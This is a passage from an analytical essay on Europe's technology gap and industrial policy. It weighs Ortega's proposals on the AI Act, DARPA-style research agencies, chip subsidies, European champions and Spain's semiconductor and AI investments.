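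Bradford disagrees in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She blames Europe's technology gap on its fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent, and Ortega lists similar causes. The timing supports them both, because Europe had lost the handset business long before the data protection law, the Digital Markets Act or the AI Act took effect.

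American companies obey the same rules in Europe and still lead, but this is a weaker argument for the same side because they had the advantage of growing large at home first. Ortega's ordering of the causes is therefore convincing for the 1990s and 2000s, but less so for AI, where the rules are already in place as Europe tries to catch up.

### The AI Act

The Commission's policy page, the European Commission's *AI Act*, says that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Its timetable has since slipped. On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026,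 gives the current dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans added by the omnibus | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside products such as machinery | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

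One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law; without one, it has to work out how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. The EU had passed the law without the engineering detail needed to apply it, which is a practical example of the fourth pitfall.

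The omnibus also simplifies duties for smaller organisations and bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo doesn't discuss Ortega.

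By Bradford's conditions, the Act should spread unevenly. The EU's market is large, but the missing standards cast doubt on its capacity to regulate, and the postponement casts doubt on its will to do so. Whether a company can limit its compliance to Europe depends on the rule. Developers train a large model once, at great expense, so a duty to test it or document its training data is likely to affect the version that everyone uses. With a finished service, a company can easily switch off a feature for European users or launch it there later.

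Evidence that other countries are copying the Act is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, and Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that also sorts AI by risk. Both resemble the EU's approach, though that doesn't prove lawmakers copied it. Japan chose a much lighter law in 2025.

The United States is pushing back against European rules, and its main target so far is the EU's platform laws. On 21 July 2026 Stanciuc reported, in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*.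 President Trump responded the next day by threatening high tariffs and announcing an investigation under Section 301, the part of American trade law that allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American business.

The fine suggests that "the U.S. rules" is too simple, because the Commission imposed it on one of America's largest companies despite open hostility from Washington. But the tariff threat shows that Washington can use trade, rather than technology, to make Europe suffer for enforcing its rules. 冯 quotes a trade consultant, Yan Guangpu, who expects such tariffs to hit European exporters that have little to do with technology. A European Google wouldn't protect them, because Europe would still be selling cars and wine to the United States.

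## What Ortega wants Europe and Spain to do

Most of Ortega's proposals are about how governments should spend on technology. He wants public agencies that fund risky research, as well as a defence industry and companies that operate on a European scale. He also described, with Otero Iglesias and Korteweg, how spending in the name of autonomy can go wrong.

### A Spanish or European DARPA

In his 2021 column for the Elcano Royal Institute, Ortega attributes part of America's technological success to its government, especially the Pentagon. He follows the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* that public agencies paid for much of the risky research behind products that later made private companies rich. His main example is DARPA, which the US government founded in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

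DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager chooses a problem that may prove too hard to solve, invites universities and companies to propose solutions, and pays several teams to try. If a team misses its targets, the manager can move its funding elsewhere. Because outsiders do the work, DARPA can also abandon a whole field without closing a laboratory.

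Ortega credits DARPA with part of the Internet, touchscreens, GPS, voice interfaces and the mRNA vaccine system that Moderna developed, which is too generous. DARPA funded the network that grew into the Internet, the research behind Apple's Siri, and Moderna when it was small. But an engineer at a British government radar laboratory invented the finger-operated touchscreen in the 1960s, and the US Air Force led the development of GPS. Both were public bodies, so these corrections weaken the case for copying DARPA in particular but not Mazzucato's argument about the state.

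Ortega takes his conditions for a successful copy of DARPA from The Economist: little bureaucracy, minimal political interference, ample funding, risky bets, and contracting out all the work. DARPA's budget in 2020 was $3.6 billion. Germany had created a civilian agency for "disruptive innovation", SPRIN-D, and Britain was setting up its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ortega asks, "How about a Spanish ARPA?", dropping the D for defence. He doesn't say what it would fund or who would run it.

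Spain would need to spend a little over $200 million a year to match DARPA's budget as a share of GDP, which could pay for several programmes. But a manager who could fund only Spanish teams would have few to choose from in a narrow field such as AI processors. This is a reason to build the agency at EU level.

In 2024 Ortega complained that Europe still had no DARPA. He doesn't mention the European Innovation Council, which the Commission launched in March 2021 with about €10 billion for seven years. The council has programme managers and a scheme for high-risk research, but Draghi's 2024 report still recommended turning that scheme into a genuine "ARPA-type agency".

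### The military as a customer

Ortega adds in his 2024 column that Europe lacks an EU-wide defence industry. He calls the American defence industries, "largely driven by the Pentagon", decisive for investment and innovation. He doesn't explain how this works, but the early history of chips offers an example. In the early 1960s the Pentagon and NASA bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, at prices few civilian customers would have paid. As the manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, civilian customers began buying them too.

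A research agency can pay for a prototype, but somebody then has to buy the first few thousand units. Kleinhans attributed Europe's dependence on foreign chips mainly to a lack of customers. Ortega acknowledges that European governments spend a lot on defence, but the biggest countries favour their own national industries. He also complains that Washington supports European defence only if Europeans buy American weapons.

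The EU has since acted on both complaints. In 2025 it created SAFE, a fund that lends member states up to €150 billion in borrowed money for defence purchases, most of which they must make jointly. At least 65% of the components, by cost, must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few other partner countries. This should help European arms makers, but orders for ammunition and air defence won't necessarily help much with chips or AI. The argument also fits AI less well than it fits the Internet, because private companies funded most of the development of today's leading models.

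### What a chip factory costs the public

In their 2022 paper for the Elcano Royal Institute and Clingendael, the three authors warn against treating subsidies for domestic factories as a quick fix. They had the European Chips Act in mind. If Europe, America and Asia all subsidise new factories without consulting one another, the world may end up with too many, and each government will then face pressure to rescue its own. They would prefer governments to share information about demand, coordinate internationally and build stockpiles before a crisis.

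Ortega's figures from 2021 show how expensive the quick fix of subsidising advanced chip factories is. He put the cost of one factory at €20 billion or more, and reported that Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wanted the state to pay 20–40% of such investments. For a €20 billion factory, that is €4–8 billion of public money. Even the lower figure is more than DARPA's 2020 budget, and more than the €3.3 billion or so that the EU budget contributed to the whole of the first Chips Act. The money for large factories therefore had to come from national governments, and few of them could afford it.

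Germany promised Intel €9.9 billion for two factories in Magdeburg, about a third of their cost of more than €30 billion. Intel announced the project a month after the warning was published, postponed it in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that Intel had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Germany had not yet paid the subsidy, so it mainly lost time.

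Another German project has gone better. In Dresden, the Taiwanese company TSMC is building a factory with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, and the state is paying about half of the €10 billion cost. The factory will make older types of chip for cars and industrial equipment, which the three European partners need. The state's share was higher than in Magdeburg, but the factory had customers from the start. The comparison suggests governments should ask who will buy the chips before deciding how much to pay. However, the Dresden factory won't make Europe less dependent on foreign AI processors.

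### Can Europe have champions without picking winners?

The three authors also warn against picking "national or binational winners", because this could stifle innovation, widen the differences between member states and leave smaller companies behind. "Binational" probably means Franco-German. In 2019 France and Germany wanted Siemens and Alstom to merge their train businesses to compete with China, but the Commission blocked the merger to protect competition within Europe. Spanish and Dutch researchers had reason to worry about such winners, which would seldom be Spanish or Dutch.

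Ortega rejected purely national champions in both 2022 and 2024. The 2022 paper recommends "collective European sets of champions". In 2024 he listed the lack of European champions among the causes of backwardness and called for champions that are European "and not only national".

The practical conflict is harder to remove, because governments still pick winners under the paper's main tool for creating these sets, the Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI). EU law normally restricts subsidies that distort competition. In an IPCEI, several governments propose a joint project with ambitious research goals, the Commission checks it, and each government then subsidises the companies it has nominated.

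Governments also pay from their own budgets, which favours rich countries. Under the 2023 IPCEI on microelectronics, they may spend up to €8.1 billion. *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), by Spain's digital ministry, lists two Spanish recipients, Openchip with €115.77 million and Semidynamics with €38.58 million. Together they receive less than 2% of the total, while Spain accounts for about 9% of the EU's economy.

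A group of companies also can't do everything that one large company can. The members of an IPCEI share some research but keep their own products, shareholders and customers, so taking part doesn't turn any of them into a European equivalent of Amazon.

Airbus, which Ortega cites as a success, is the best evidence that a group of companies can become a champion. It began in 1970 as a Franco-German consortium, Spain joined the following year, and it became a single company only in 2001. It had three decades of state support, in an industry where factories in different countries can build separate parts of the same product. By contrast, cloud services and social networks gain their advantage from running one system for as many users as possible. Gaia-X, a Franco-German initiative to build a European alternative to the American cloud companies, produced common standards but left Europe dependent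 on foreign providers.

"Collective European sets of champions" is therefore a reasonable answer for aircraft, satellites and chip research, but a poor one for the platforms Ortega names most often, though he concedes that Europe may not need its own Google. For platforms, his proposals for a larger capital market and a real single market are more promising, since they would let a company grow across Europe without any government choosing it first. The European Tech Champions Initiative, to which Spain has contributed €700 million, already works a little like this, since it puts public money into private investment funds, which then choose the companies.

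### Swapped dependencies and money without a plan

The 2022 paper also warns against replacing one dependency with another. It gives the example of renewable energy, which reduces Europe's need for imported fuel but requires metals that only a few countries supply.

The EU's AI gigafactories now raise the same problem. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is a little over €4 billion each. If governments paid the 20–40% that Altmaier wanted for chips, the public share would total €6–12 billion. The gigafactories would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies but more dependent on American chip designers. This is probably still an improvement, because a processor already in a European data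 centre keeps working after an export ban. The EU will need a method for comparing two dependencies, which the three authors do not offer.

They also worry that governments will pursue national goals and neglect common ones. The Lisbon Strategy of 2000 failed in this way because it relied on what they call "an empty system of governance". To avoid a repeat, they supported a plan for each country to write a digital roadmap and for the Commission to report on progress every year. The EU adopted this system in 2022. The annual reports show that the EU is still falling short of its target of a 20% share of the world chip market, which the European Court of Auditors considers very unlikely to be met.

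The authors recognized that reports might not be enough. They wanted to add recommendations for each country and to pay out EU money only when governments met agreed milestones, as in the €750 billion pandemic recovery fund. This would also address the last pitfall they identified, asking for more money without a plan for using it. But that fund's deadline for milestones passed in August 2026, so the EU now needs another source of money to get governments to follow its recommendations.

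The authors suggest common EU debt, "even of limited size". It would lower the cost of borrowing and give investors around the world another safe asset in euros. If more international business then took place in euros, American financial sanctions would have less effect on Europe. This remedy addresses Ortega's Iran example most directly, because Europe gave way there over access to the American financial system. The effect would be slow, however, because the dollar's position rests partly on an enormous market in American government debt, which a small European issue would not come close to matching.

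The EU's newest plan, the Tech Sovereignty Package, follows some of this advice. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, with measures on chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software (Comisión Europea, *La Comisión propone un paquete de soberanía tecnológica*, 2026). The chips proposal gives more weight to demand, which is a lesson of the Magdeburg failure. But the Commission also wants a leading-edge factory, and it could easily repeat the mistake there if nobody has first agreed to buy the chips.

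### How much should Europe build for itself?

EuroStack is the most ambitious answer to this question. In *El reto de la soberanía tecnológica*, Oliver Llorente (2025) describes it as a plan for European alternatives in all seven layers of digital technology: raw materials, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud services, software, and data and AI. A sovereign technology fund would start with €10 billion in its first year and reach €300 billion after ten years. Public bodies would have to buy European technology, and a new agency for disruptive innovation would support researchers, much as Ortega wants.

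The plan's breadth is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper's advice that the EU occupy strategic positions in supply chains rather than control whole ones. Critics of EuroStack call it disguised protectionism and a waste of public money on things that already exist. Oliver Llorente is more sympathetic, but she finds parts of it closer to wishful thinking than a workable plan. She also points out that it doesn't cover how Europe would train new specialists or prepare its civil servants to run it.

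A more modest aim would be to build just enough European capacity to keep essential services running if Washington cut off access. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations describes the danger in *Get over your X*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles. He imagines an executive order that gives the American president the power to declare a "digital security emergency" and to limit or shut down cloud and AI services for foreign users. He also gives real precedents. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him, and American officials threatened to switch off Starlink, the satellite internet service, in Ukraine. Nor does Verdi think the risk ends with Trump, since it was the Biden administration that limited how many AI chips some EU countries could import. (The Trump administration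 withdrew that rule in May 2025, before it took effect.)

Building just enough for backup would cost much less than EuroStack, since a hospital's backup system doesn't have to outperform Amazon's. This approach is also close to the "controlled interdependence" that Ortega and his co-authors recommend. But it would be hard to keep such a system good enough in normal times, when most customers will prefer the American service. Public bodies would have to use it every day and pay for its upkeep. The approach would also do little for economic growth, which matters to Ortega as much as security does.

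Norman Lewis of the think tank MCC Brussels thinks the whole approach is wrong. In Brussels Signal's *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit*, he argues that state-led sovereignty programmes don't create companies like ASML, which grew over decades through engineering, patient investors and networks of suppliers. He lists Gaia-X, the Intel factory and the bankrupt battery maker Northvolt as failures of the political approach. He also cites Minitel, the French online service of the 1980s, which was popular and ahead of its time but was a closed national system that made it harder for France to adapt to the open Internet. Lewis wants Europe to aim for more "chokepoints", products the rest of the world can't do without.

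ASML's history largely supports Lewis's argument. Philips and ASM International founded the company in 1984 to sell machines, and in 2012 its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares and helped pay for its newest technology. But ASML also received Dutch and European research subsidies, and American government laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet light. Lewis's other models fit his argument less well. Airbus was a political project to compete with American aircraft makers, and the Flemish government founded IMEC, the Belgian chip research centre that he praises. The open Internet that replaced Minitel also began with DARPA, the American defence research agency.

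Lewis is right that declaring an industry strategic doesn't make it competitive, and Ortega would probably agree. Both also want a real single market and indispensable European products. They disagree about the state's role, and the record supports Ortega's view that public money can help build companies that make such products. However, the successful cases took decades, and most political programmes promise results much sooner.

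### Spain

In 2021, Ortega cited Spain's draft Start-ups Law as an example of a national reform that would not be enough because each country's market is too small. The law, passed in December 2022, lowered taxes for new companies and made visas easier for foreign workers to get. The ministry now counts more than 2,300 certified start-ups and nine active "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. Ortega had counted four unicorns in 2018. The current total rises to 17 if it includes companies that started in Spain but now operate from elsewhere, which is consistent with his complaint that founders leave.

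In 2018 he was mostly interested in what Spain could gain from China. In the Elcano Royal Institute's *Technological cooperation between Spain and China*, he wrote that Spain had failed to set priorities among technologies and recommended a joint strategy with Beijing, more exchanges of researchers and a science attaché at the Spanish embassy. Spain's agency for industrial technology had one delegate and one assistant in all of China. He wanted cooperation based on reciprocity and complementary strengths, and he listed 5G among the fields in which both countries were advanced.

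In the Elcano Royal Institute's *Prospects for scientific and technological cooperation between Spain and China*, Ortega and Mario Esteban warned of Chinese "techno-nationalism". Beijing helped its companies to buy foreign technology, required foreign companies to hand over theirs, and reserved state support for entirely Chinese firms. In a later analysis quoted in Iberchina's *Las relaciones España-China en el contexto de la UE*, Ortega wrote that Spanish enthusiasm for Chinese investment had waned and that Spain wanted a European "special path" between Washington and Beijing. The Spanish government has found that path difficult to follow. In August 2025, citing strategic autonomy, it cancelled a €10 million contract that would have put Huawei equipment in the national research network.

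Spain has since set the priorities that Ortega found missing. The Spanish government's February 2026 roadmap, *Acelerar la soberanía digital en España*, identifies critical technologies and those in which the country can compete. Public investment in chips, however, has been much smaller than planned. In 2022 the government announced up to €12.25 billion for chips by 2027, most of it for factories. By August 2026 its technology investment company, SETT, had directed a little over €800 million to semiconductors, or more than €1.3 billion including a planned IMEC centre in Málaga. The Diplomat in Spain attributes the difficulties to slow administration, a shortage of specialised engineers and competition among European regions to attract factories.

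The smaller programme may suit Spain better than a giant factory would. The ministry said in 2025 that the Málaga centre would be IMEC's first advanced research clean room outside Belgium. SETT has also invested in Sparc, a company in Vigo that makes chips that use light. Both are the kind of specialised position the 2022 paper recommends. Digital minister Óscar López still insists that Europe "must have" chip factories, according to the ministry's *Óscar López defiende la soberanía digital de España* (2026). SETT's other investments look less disciplined, as they include Lookiero, an online fashion company, which is hard to reconcile with any strict definition of "strategic".

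In AI, Spain has built something close to "just enough" with ALIA, a family of open models that the state trained in Spanish and the country's other official languages. Town councils and the tax agency already use the models and can run them without a foreign supplier. Spain is also bidding for one of the EU's gigafactories, with an investment that could exceed €4 billion.

Ortega has made no known proposals on industrial policy in 2025 or 2026. In Agenda Pública, he opposed the social media ban that the Spanish government wants to introduce for under-16s.
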